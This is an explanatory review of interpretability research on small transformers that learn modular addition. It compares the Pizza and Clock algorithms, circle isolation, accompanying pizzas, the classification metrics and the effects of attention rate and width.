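Yip and colleagues tested the account on transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons. Their main example uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in their input and over 98% of the variation in their outgoing weights. At frequency 12, doubling the angle of the incoming weights explains over 99% of the variation in the angle of the outgoing weights (R² > 0.99).

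The researchers then compared the sum of the rectangles with the exact integral. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error without trying every input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can differ from the curve by at most twice the distance to the neuron's direction. They added up these worst cases, plus an allowance for imperfect doubling, to get the limit.

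| Frequency | Measured relative error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed bound is informative, since predicting zero for every input would give a relative error of 1. But it is loose, at 11 to 16 times the measured error, mainly because Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for overestimates in one part of the circle cancelling underestimates in another. The guarantee also covers only the main part of the neuron layer's output, not the network's complete logits.

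The neurons are spaced less evenly than neat rectangles would be. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring directions average 3.1° with a standard deviation of 2.8°, which is nearly as uneven as random placement. A 3.1° gap implies about 116 neurons, and that many equally weighted neurons in random directions would typically miss the integral by more than 20%. The measured error is small, so the trained weights must compensate for much of the unevenness.

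The account fits most networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, and another 27 had fewer than ten neurons that didn't match. The researchers continued with the 100 networks in which every neuron matched. In 78 of these, the doubled angle held with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. The 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 in 295 of them, or 82%.

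The two-layer network with p = 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* has a similar structure, with doubled angles and directions spread nearly uniformly around the circle.

That network also provides a direct test of the absolute value's role. A ReLU is the sum of two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

If the neurons' directions are balanced, the x/2 parts cancel across the layer, and only the absolute values matter. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that accuracy stayed at 100% when |x| replaced the ReLU in the trained network, but fell to 4.1% when x replaced it, which is about the level of guessing among 23 answers.

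In Yip and colleagues' main network the cancellation is incomplete, and this shows in the logits:

| Part of the output | R² of the Pizza formula | R² of the Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| From the absolute-value half of the ReLU only | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Complete logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The absolute values produce almost exactly the Pizza's logits, but the complete logits are closer to the Clock's. The score of 0.86 only weakly supports the Pizza formula, since pure Clock logits would score 0.81. Yip and colleagues trace the difference between the absolute values' logits and the complete logits to a weaker wave in each neuron's input, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite, where the midpoint alone gives almost no signal.

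## Several circles and several algorithms in one network

The Pizza algorithm gives almost no signal when its two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Model A still answers all 3,481 pairs correctly because it has several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

### One circle at a time

Zhong and colleagues measured what a circle contributes with a procedure they call circle isolation. They keep one pair of principal components of the trained embedding, such as the first and second, delete the others, and leave the later weights unchanged. Every number now lies on a single circle, and they run all pairs of numbers through the network again.

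With one circle, Model A gets 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Its accuracy falls to zero at particular values of a−b, whatever the sum is.

The Pizza's formula predicts which values these should be. The midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, is smallest when k(a−b) leaves a remainder of 29 or 30 after division by 59. For k = 17 this happens when a and b differ by 26, for k = 3 when they differ by 10, and for k = 44 when they differ by 2. These are the distances on Model A's three main circles:

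| Difference between a and b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Each circle has its own blind spot, but at least one other circle gives a usable signal there. With all three circles (the first six principal components), Model A's accuracy rises to 91.4%.

Isolating each circle also makes the logits easier to compare with the two formulas, because the patterns of different circles no longer overlap. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explains 99.2% to 99.3% of the variation in Model A's logits, while the Clock formula explains about 75%.

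In Model B, by contrast, accuracy on an isolated circle doesn't depend on a−b, and it reaches 100% with three circles. The model's logits for the correct answer vary with a+b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that Model B computes the position of the sum almost exactly, so all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but that its final comparison with the candidate answers becomes unreliable without the other circles.

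Testing a single circle in isolation may understate what it can do, since training adjusted the later weights to work with all the circles. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) avoids this problem by training networks that have room for only one circle. They have constant attention, p = 17, and embeddings of two values per number. The paper tried four weight decay settings with 100 runs each, and the number of runs that formed circles was 0, 1, 12 and 18. The average accuracy of the circular networks on held-out pairs was between 60% and 77%. So a single circle doesn't solve the task even when the network is trained with only one, at least in this small design.

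### How a second circle corrects the first

Consider the pair (30, 4) with p = 59. The correct answer is 34. The two numbers differ by 26, so they are almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 17, but not on the circle with k = 3. If both circles follow the Pizza formula exactly and have equal weight, the logits are:

| Candidate | k = 17 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (correct) | 0.0266 | 0.5304 | 0.5570 |
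| 41 | 0.0265 | −0.3275 | −0.3010 |
| 54 | 0.0021 | 0.5274 | 0.5295 |

On the first circle, 34 scores only 0.00015 higher than the next number, 41, so a small error elsewhere in the network could reverse their order. The second circle rules out 41, and the next number there is 54, 0.0030 behind 34. When the circles' scores are added, the lead over 54 grows to 0.0275, about nine times the lead on the second circle alone. Even a circle with a weak signal helps, because the numbers that score closest to 34 differ from circle to circle.

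Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction by an ensemble, in which several imperfect versions of an algorithm together give a more reliable answer. A Clock also adds up several circles, although it has no blind spots at particular differences between the inputs. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares this to waves that reinforce each other at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

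The cancellation can be complete when a network uses every frequency. In the p = 23 network of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the 512 neurons together cover all 11 distinguishable frequencies. If the circles for these frequencies all gave exact Clock logits with equal weight, the total would be 11 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

Networks usually keep fewer circles. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side, and found three to five circles after training. With only one frequency isolated, the networks couldn't do the task. The loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three.

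### Accompanying pizzas

Reordering the numbers doesn't always help. On the 12-point clock, the four circles that keep all twelve numbers apart have k = 1, 5, 7 and 11. Numbers that differ by 6 are opposite each other on all four, so each circle fails on (1, 7).

A circle with doubled angles can repair this. Zhong and colleagues found three such circles in Model A, one for each main circle, and named them accompanying pizzas. An accompanying pizza places a at the angle 2w_k a and takes the midpoint in the usual way:

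midpoint = cos(w_k(a−b)) × (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b))).

The midpoint already lies along the direction of the sum, because the angles were doubled at the start. The network compares it with each candidate's position on the main circle, at angle w_k c, and reverses the sign:

logit = −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

When a and b are opposite each other on the main circle, cos(w_k(a−b)) is −1. The two minus signs cancel, so the right answer gets a logit of 1.

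For (1, 7) with k = 1, the doubled angles are 60° and 420°, which are the same direction, so the midpoint is on the rim at 60°. Reversing the sign moves it to 240°, the position of 8, which is the correct answer. For (2, 8), which the main circle can't distinguish from (1, 7), the same steps give 300°, the position of 10.

None of this needs a ReLU or a multiplication of the inputs. Another school identity gives the output as

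−½ cos(w_k(2a−c)) − ½ cos(w_k(2b−c)),

which is one term for a plus one term for b. This also means that the accompanying pizza can't do the task alone, because no such sum can compute the cosine of the summed angle for every pair. For (1, 1) it gives the right answer, 2, a logit of −1, and gives 8 a logit of +1.

The accompanying pizza therefore needs less weight than the main circle. If the main circle has weight 1 and the accompanying one has weight β, the logit for c is

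[|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| − β cos(w_k(a−b))] × cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The correct answer scores highest for every input pair as long as the bracket is positive, which holds for any β between 0 and 1. The bracket equals β for opposite inputs and 1 − β for equal inputs, and it never falls below the smaller of these two values.

### How much the accompanying circles matter

When Zhong and colleagues isolated Model A's accompanying circles one at a time, the formula explained 97.6%, 97.2% and 97.7% of the variation in the logits.

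Their effect on the finished network's answers is small. Together they achieve only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them from Model A lowers its accuracy only to 99.7%. (This is higher than the 91.4% from circle isolation, presumably because removing the accompanying circles leaves the minor components of the embedding in place. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

The accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to handle inputs that the main circles handle poorly, and that weight decay later shrinks them because they contribute little. This result comes from a single point in training, so it gives the conjecture only limited support.

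Accuracy may also understate the importance of accompanying pizzas. Yip and colleagues found a weaker wave at twice a neuron's main frequency that makes a similar correction. It was the second-strongest input wave in about 84% of the neurons across their 151 networks. They showed that its contribution to the logits is proportional to −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the accompanying pizza's formula. The minus sign comes from the wave's angle, which is twice the main wave's angle plus a half-turn. The wave reaches the output through the linear half of the ReLU.

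This correction can make a Pizza's logits look like a Clock's. The bracket varies between 0 and 1 without the correction, but only between 0.36 and 0.71 with β = 0.36. Logits of this form would give an R² of 0.98 for the Clock formula and 0.87 for the Pizza formula, close to the 0.98 and 0.86 from Yip and colleagues' main network. Clock-like logits are therefore weak evidence for a Clock unless one also checks for doubled frequencies.

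Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 for Model A, and trained for half as many epochs. The correction is stronger in their networks, which fits the conjecture that weight decay removes it, although the set-ups also differ in other ways.

### Is any network part Clock and part Pizza?

Researchers have described a network as having several algorithms in three different situations: when it runs copies of the same algorithm at different frequencies, when it runs different algorithms on different circles, and when one pattern replaces another during training.

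It is well established that one network can contain copies of the same algorithm at different frequencies. Model A has three Pizzas, and deleting circles shows that its answers depend on more than one of them. McCracken and colleagues grouped the neurons of Model A and of a Clock network by frequency, and found that each of three groups contributes to the logits in the Clock network too.

The evidence for hybrids, with a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another, is much weaker. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention across many training runs, their measurements changed continuously from Pizza-like to Clock-like values. They inferred that some networks lie between the two algorithms, and suggested that these could use some principal components for a Clock and others for a Pizza. But they didn't show a network that does this, and a network in which every circle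 is halfway between the two algorithms would also give intermediate measurements.

No published study appears to demonstrate a Clock circle and a Pizza circle in the same trained network. The closest candidate may be the p = 113 network in which Nanda and colleagues first identified the Clock. Its attention heads form products at only two of the five main frequencies, a split one would expect in a network that used both algorithms. However, nobody had described the Pizza yet, so Nanda and colleagues didn't compare each circle's logits with both formulas.

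Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that the Clock occurs in trained networks, which would rule out hybrids as well. They examined the inputs to the neurons at frequency 21 in a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. The inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a Clock's inputs should lie only on the rim. In networks with learned attention, they did find a few neurons that combine a wave in a+b with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, all at the same frequency. This mixture is within one circle, whereas Zhong and colleagues had proposed that different circles use different algorithms.

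### Patterns that change during training

Zhong and colleagues also tracked a network with fully learned attention during training. Early on, its isolated logits depended on a−b, as they do in a Pizza network. This dependence gradually faded. They titled this result "Pizza Occurs Early in the Clock Training".

The title is stronger than the evidence supports. The evidence is a series of plots of one network at successive stages of training, without measurements, and some of the isolated components may not have been circles. Untrained attention weights tend to be nearly equal, so the network may simply have resembled Model A at first. The fading dependence on a−b also doesn't prove that the network switched to multiplying its inputs, since a growing accompanying pizza would weaken that dependence too.

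Changes in which circles a network uses are better documented. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, all frequencies have similar strength in the random starting values, and most then shrink to almost nothing. Frequencies that start stronger are more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. To test whether starting strength causes survival, the researchers changed the strength of one frequency before training. It almost always survived when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

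*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds similar competition inside each neuron. A frequency grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron if it starts out strong and its incoming and outgoing waves are already close to the doubled-angle relation. Both studies help explain which frequencies a network ends up with, but neither shows a network changing from a Pizza to a Clock.

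## How a trained network is assigned to one algorithm

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues turned the differences they had seen between Models A and B into two scores, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, so that they could classify many networks without examining each one's weights by hand. They also measured how well each algorithm's formula fits a network's logits.

| Test | Ideal Clock | Ideal Pizza | Model B (read as Clock) | Model A (read as Pizza) |
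|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Fit of the Clock formula | 100% | 80% | not reported | 75% |
| Fit of the Pizza formula | 80% | 100% | not reported | 99% |

Gradient symmetricity depends on how the logits change when the embeddings change. Distance irrelevance and the fits depend only on the logits, so they give the same results for any two networks with identical logits, even if the networks compute those logits differently.

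### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity is the average, over many triples (a, b, c), of the cosine of the angle between two gradients. Here a and b are the two inputs and c is any candidate answer. One gradient is that of c's logit with respect to a's embedding, and the other is that of the same logit with respect to b's embedding. Each points in the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the logit fastest. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

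For an ideal Clock with one circle, the cosine has a simple form. Let θ, φ and ψ again be the angles of a, b and c. Differentiating the Clock's logit with respect to the two coordinates of a's point, and then of b's point, gives

gradient for a = (cos(ψ − φ), sin(ψ − φ))

gradient for b = (cos(ψ − θ), sin(ψ − θ)).

The logit rises fastest when a's point moves in the direction at angle w_k(c − b), and when b's point moves in the direction at angle w_k(c − a). The angle between these directions is w_k(a − b), so its cosine, cos(w_k(a − b)), does not depend on c.

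On the 12-point circle, 8 and 6 are 60° apart, so the cosine is 0.5. It is 1 for equal inputs and −1 for opposite inputs. Every difference a−b occurs equally often across all pairs, so the cosines cancel and an ideal Clock scores 0, even with several circles.

An ideal Pizza scores 1 because its logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings. The same small change to either embedding has the same effect on the sum, so the gradients with respect to the two embeddings are identical.

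Zhong and colleagues measured 0.9937 for Model A and 0.3336 for Model B. Model A's small shortfall probably comes from the skip connection, which gives b's embedding a second route to the neurons that a's embedding doesn't have. Model B is much further from its ideal value. To save time, they averaged over a random sample of 100 triples rather than all 205,379, but sampling error can't explain a score of 0.33, because the standard error of such a sample would be about 0.07 for an ideal one-circle Clock.

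One possible explanation is that Model B's attention passes on a plain sum of the embeddings along with the products. Two of the four heads in Nanda and colleagues' network did this. A plain sum makes the gradients more alike, which raises the score.

A score of 1 doesn't show that a network has learned the Pizza algorithm, because any network that starts by adding the two embeddings scores 1, even an untrained one with random weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore use a high score only to rule out the Clock, reasoning that multiplying the inputs makes the gradients unequal. A low score shows that the network treats the two embeddings differently, which it can do without multiplying them.

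### Distance irrelevance

The correct logit is the network's logit for the right answer, c = a+b. For that answer, cos(w_k(a+b−c)) equals 1 in both formulas. The correct logit of an ideal Clock is therefore always 1, while that of an ideal one-circle Pizza is |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, a factor that only the Pizza formula has.

Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct logits remains when the difference a−b is held fixed. With p = 59, the 3,481 pairs form 59 groups of 59, one group for each value of a−b. The score is

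(average standard deviation within a group) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In an ideal Pizza, all pairs in a group have the same correct logit, so the numerator and the score are both 0. This is also true with several circles, because the sum of their correct logits still depends only on a−b.

The score is undefined for an ideal Clock, because its correct logits are all equal, which makes both standard deviations 0 and the ratio 0/0. A real network's correct logits always vary a little, so it does have a score, but that score measures how the network departs from the Clock formula. If these departures depend only on a+b, the score is exactly 1, since each group contains every sum once. If they are random, the score is about 0.99 for p = 59.

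A score q is easier to interpret when squared, because the difference a−b can account for at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits. This limit is 97% for Model A, which scored 0.17, and 28% for Model B, which scored 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues report that Pizzas typically score between 0 and 0.4, and Clocks between 0.4 and 1. To separate the two algorithms across many training runs, however, they used a cut-off of 0.6, together with a cut-off of 0.98 for gradient symmetricity. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore in the typical Clock range but on the Pizza side of the 0.6 cut-off.

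Zhong and colleagues classify a network with a low distance irrelevance as a Pizza, even if its gradient symmetricity is also low. This conflict was rare in their experiments, where networks with a low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1. A network that scores high on both measures is harder to classify, because it isn't a Clock by their rules but lacks the logit pattern that defines a Pizza.

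Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it is also insensitive to how much the correct logits vary. Suppose a network's correct logits all lie between 99.9 and 100.1 and vary only with a−b. Its logits are very close to those of an ideal Clock, but its distance irrelevance is 0.

The opposite error can occur as well. An accompanying pizza, the circle with doubled angles that helps with nearly opposite inputs, makes the correct logits more even. Any unrelated variation then makes up a larger share of the total. Take a one-circle Pizza whose correct logits also vary randomly within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.05:

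| Weight of the accompanying pizza | Standard deviation due to a−b | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.16 |
| 0.36 | 0.082 | 0.52 |

The second weight closely reproduced the logit fits of Yip and colleagues' main network. The main circle works the same way in both rows, and neither involves multiplying the inputs, but the correction moves the network out of the typical Pizza range.

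### Fitting the two formulas to the logits

On Model A's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

If its scale is fitted, the Clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in a perfect Pizza's logits, because the two formulas overlap so much. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that Model A is mostly a Clock.

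Zhong and colleagues used a slightly different measure. They rescaled the logits and the formula's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then compared them directly. If the correlation between the two is r, their difference has variance 2 − 2r, so the share of variance explained is 2r − 1. Between a perfect Pizza's logits and the Clock formula, r is √0.81 = 0.90, so the share is 0.80.

The Clock formula would score 80% on a perfect Pizza, so 80% is the baseline for judging its score on Model A. Its actual score is slightly lower. The Pizza formula's 99% on Model A is strong evidence about the shape of the logits, because that formula would score only 80% on a perfect Clock.

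Zhong and colleagues published the fits only for Model A, so there is no such comparison for Model B. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is its two scores and how its accuracy and correct logits behave on isolated circles.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a stricter test. It fits the Clock formula first, then adds the Pizza formula and measures the increase in the fraction of variance explained. The increase is 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits, which is all the variance the Clock formula leaves unexplained, and 0.001 on pure noise.

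The paper applied this test to networks with p = 31 trained with different learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. The gain was at most 0.0012 in every network, so adding the Pizza formula helped no more than it does with noise. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. With p = 31, random variation alone would give about 0.98, so there is almost no sign that the correct logits depend on a−b.

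Neither test would be enough on its own. When a network has an accompanying pizza of weight 0.36, adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula gains only 0.009, and at a weight of about 0.45 it gains nothing. Such a network would pass the stricter test even though it finds midpoints. Its distance irrelevance would show that it finds them, as long as its correct logits had little other variation.

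Together, the two results are good evidence that the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are not Pizzas, but weaker evidence for the Clock formula. That formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of networks trained in the standard way, and between 42% and 90% for the other learning rules. The fitted Clock formula still gave the right answer for every held-out pair in the networks where the paper checked this, so it captures what decides the answer, although much of the variation in the logits fits neither formula.

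### Clock-like scores without multiplication

The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have no attention. They receive a and b as separate inputs, and each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the two. No component multiplies one input by the other, yet the distance irrelevance is close to 1.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2023. They trained a concatenation network, which receives the two embeddings side by side and has one ReLU layer, and a sum network, which adds the embeddings first. The concatenation network generally had a very high distance irrelevance. After circle isolation, the logits of one of these concatenation networks resembled a Clock's but were not the same. Zhong and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

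Whether a network's logits resemble a Pizza's or a Clock's can depend on whether its neurons apply the same shift to both inputs. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which have the same frequency but can have different shifts. In a sum network, both numbers pass through the same weights, so the two shifts are equal and the logit for the correct answer depends on a−b, as in a Pizza. A concatenation network has separate weights for a and b, so the shifts can differ. If there are many neurons with independent shifts, the dependence on a−b can average out, which gives logits of the Clock's form, as in the hand-built network of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.

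Such a network even has an ideal Clock's gradient symmetricity. In the limit of many neurons, its logit for c depends on the angles of a and b only through θ + φ − ψ and is symmetric in the lengths of the two embeddings. The gradients at the two points therefore have equal radial components and equal tangential components, so the angle between the gradients is the same as the angle between the points. The cosine of this angle is again cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages 0.

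So this network would be indistinguishable from an ideal Clock on every test in this section, because its logits fit the Clock formula perfectly, its correct logits don't vary, and its gradient symmetricity is 0. But it never multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. A high distance irrelevance in a network without attention therefore shows only that the correct logits don't depend much on a−b. Both a Clock and a set of neurons with unequal shifts can achieve this.

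This network is a Clock if the term covers any network with logits of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)), but not if a Clock must compute the point at the summed angle by multiplication before the neurons, as Zhong and colleagues describe.

### Testing the scores on four kinds of network

In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both scores for sum networks, concatenation networks, and transformers with constant and with learned attention. They kept p = 59 but used all 205,379 triples for gradient symmetricity, which removes the sampling error.

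Sum networks were near one extreme, with high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and concatenation networks were near the other, with the reverse. Transformers with learned attention were spread widely between the two. Those with constant attention were closer to the sum networks, but the two kinds of transformer overlapped substantially. Gradient symmetricity separated them better than distance irrelevance did, but neither score separated them in every case.

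Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the scores detect only whether neurons have different phases (their term for the shifts) for the two inputs. The sum and concatenation networks, which are at opposite extremes, support this conclusion. Neither has attention, so multiplication by attention can't explain the difference between their scores. If the scores specifically detected a Clock's multiplication, the concatenation networks shouldn't be at the Clock end.

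The overlap between the two kinds of transformer is weaker evidence, because the scores are meant to classify algorithms, and a network with learned attention doesn't have to use it to multiply. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a transformer of width 1,024 with fully learned attention that scored as a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. If some networks with learned attention are Pizzas, the two kinds of transformer will overlap even if the scores classify every network correctly.

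Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also play down a large gap. They compared the distributions of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different.

| Networks compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Sum and constant attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
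| Sum and learned attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Sum and concatenation | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The paper's text describes constant and learned attention as very close under all metrics, which is fair for distance irrelevance but not for gradient symmetricity. On distance irrelevance, the discrepancy between them is a sixth of the one between sum and concatenation networks. On gradient symmetricity it is more than half, and the paper's own table labels the value of 0.775 a "very strong difference".

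A discrepancy of this kind measures how well two groups separate, not how far apart their scores are. Sum networks always have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1. If constant-attention networks all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, the discrepancy would be large even though the scores were nearly equal. So a discrepancy of 0.775 means that learned attention changes the distribution of gradient symmetricity, but it doesn't measure how much a typical network's score changes.

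The cause of the change is also uncertain, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained the two kinds of transformer with different settings. The learning rate was three times as high for learned attention, and the weight decay 25 times as strong. Some of the change may come from these settings rather than from attention itself.

If attention is responsible, it could lower gradient symmetricity by giving neurons unequal phases or by multiplying the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report signs of both, and describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. Learned attention makes it easier for neurons to have unequal phases, and a few neurons also receive a wave in a+b, which requires multiplying the inputs. Gradient symmetricity averages the effects of all the neurons, so separating the two causes requires examining what each neuron receives.

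## How attention, width and depth shift the choice

Model A has constant attention, and Model B has fully learned attention. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks between these extremes, with different widths and depths, to find where the learned algorithm changes from Pizza to Clock.

### Mixing constant and learned attention

The setting that moves a network between the extremes is the attention rate, α, which runs from 0 to 1. Each attention head computes its table of weights M as usual. The network then uses

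M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

in its place, where J is a table of the same size filled with ones. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A's constant attention, and a rate of 1 gives Model B's.

Suppose a head's learned weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for the pair (8, 6), and 0.4 and 0.6 for (9, 6). The weights it applies are then:

| α | Weights on 8 and 6 | Weights on 9 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
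| 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

With fully learned attention, the weight on 6 doubles when its partner changes from 8 to 9. At α = 0.5 it rises by less than a quarter, and at α = 0 it doesn't change.

Some algebra shows what this does to the Clock's multiplication. If A is the learned weight on a, and v(a) and v(b) are the vectors that the head carries over, its output is

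(1 − α/2)(v(a) + v(b)) + α(A − ½)(v(a) − v(b)).

The first term is a plain sum, which is enough for the Pizza algorithm. Products can come only from the second term, because A depends on both numbers. Relative to the plain sum, the second term is three times as strong at α = 1 as at α = 0.5, so a rate of 0.5 is closer to constant attention than to full attention.

Multiplication is still possible at any attention rate α above zero. Two heads that carry opposite vectors cancel each other's plain sums and leave α(A₁ − A₂)(v(a) − v(b)), where A₁ and A₂ are their learned weights on a. At α = 0.1, the vectors would need to be ten times as large as at α = 1 to give the same result, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

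Constant attention is not a handicap for modular addition. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) sets the attention scores to zero, so a, b and the equals sign each get a weight of 1/3. Its rationale is that a plain sum of the inputs is enough for modular addition, so attention doesn't need to be learned. A network with an intermediate attention rate could therefore learn either method, and the experiments show which one training tends to produce.

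### Where Pizzas give way to Clocks

Zhong and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, all with p = 59 and with attention rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1:

| Layers | Width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 1 | 32 to 512 |
| 2 to 4 | 128 |

Width is the number of values in each embedding, and most of the network grows with it. The network always has four attention heads, which split the width equally, and its neuron layer has four times as many neurons as the width. Increasing the width from 32 to 512 therefore enlarges each head from 8 to 128 dimensions and the neuron layer from 128 to 2,048 neurons.

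In one-layer networks of width 128, low attention rates gave Pizza-like scores and high rates gave Clock-like scores. These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, about a third of the one-layer runs. Zhong and colleagues call the change a phase transition. They describe such transitions as sharp in their introduction, but describe a continuous change in their results section. Because the scores pass through intermediate values, no single attention rate marks a switch from one algorithm to the other.

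In the second set of experiments, the transition occurred at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so a rate that produces a Clock in a narrow network can produce a Pizza in a wide one.

To draw the boundary, Zhong and colleagues sorted the runs by their usual cut-offs, 0.98 for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. They then used logistic regression to estimate how likely a run is to fall on one side of a cut-off, given its width and attention rate. The boundary is the line where both sides are equally likely.

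"The Clock and the Pizza" describes the boundary between Pizza-like and Clock-like runs as almost linear. The straight line in its plot isn't evidence for this, because an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs always produces a straight boundary. The line's position also depends on the cut-offs, since the scores change gradually. Its slope is more informative because it reflects how the mix of the two kinds of run changes with width.

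Much less is known about depth, and the experiments by Zhong and colleagues don't establish whether extra layers favour the Pizza or the Clock. Only about one in ten of their networks with two to four layers had circular embeddings, which left few to classify. Some of these had Pizza-like scores, but they analysed the transition point only for one-layer networks.

In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers, and compared the shapes that the inputs form inside the networks. Constant and learned attention gave nearly identical results at every depth. The comparison counts holes (a ring has one and a disc has none), so it could miss differences in the logits that don't change the shape.

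### What might cause the shift

Zhong and colleagues explain both trends by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which compute weighted sums. Raising the attention rate strengthens attention, which favours the Clock's multiplication, while lowering it makes the network rely more on the linear layers and the ReLU, which suit the Pizza.

They explain the effect of width by saying that attention benefits less from it than the neuron layer does. For any pair of numbers, each head has only one free weight at the position where the network reads off its answer, because the learned weights on a and b add up to 1. The four heads therefore have four free weights at any width, while the neuron layer grows from 32 neurons per free weight at width 32 to 512 at width 512.

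No experiment in the 2023 paper isolates this cause. Widening the network enlarges the embeddings, heads and neuron layer together. Changing the number of heads at a fixed width, or enlarging only the neuron layer, would test the explanation more directly.

Some of the boundary's slope could come from the training settings rather than from the capacity of the linear layers. Zhong and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay at every width. AdamW changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever the size of the network, so a step can change the output of a wide network more than that of a narrow one.

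Varying the attention rate α doesn't isolate the effect of attention either. The weights on the two numbers add up to 2 − α, so raising the rate from 0 to 1 also halves their total. Weights in later layers can compensate, but networks with different rates start training with signals of different sizes.

Later work also raises doubts about whether the boundary separates two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues found similar neurons in published Pizza and Clock networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two scores detect only unequal shifts. If they're right, the 2023 experiments track a gradual change in those shifts, not a switch between algorithms.

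Networks with constant and learned attention also overlapped more in 2025 than the 2023 boundary might suggest. Differences in settings may partly explain this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 1,024 neurons per layer with embeddings of 128 values, twice as many neurons as Zhong and colleagues used at that width. They also used far weaker weight decay and trained on small batches of 59 pairs. If a larger neuron layer favours the Pizza, as the 2023 explanation implies, more of their networks with learned attention should look like Pizzas. Settings can't explain all of the overlap, because they also found the Pizza's disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained.

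### A Pizza with fully learned attention

If the boundary keeps rising with width, wide enough models should learn Pizza even at an attention rate of 1. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training one-layer transformers of width 1,024, twice the largest width in their earlier experiments, with ordinary learned attention.

After several tries they obtained the Pizza mentioned earlier. Its scores, 0.156 and 0.995, are slightly more Pizza-like than Model A's.

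A network with learned attention can therefore implement a Clock but doesn't have to. Its neurons still receive something close to a plain sum if its attention weights stay near one half, or if pairs of heads have uneven weights that cancel, as two heads did in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

The result agrees with the extrapolated boundary but only weakly confirms it. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many tries they needed or how the other networks scored, so their one success shows that such a Pizza can occur at this width, but not that Pizzas are common there.

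### Changes that kept the pattern

Zhong and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiments with three changes to the design, and report very similar results each time.

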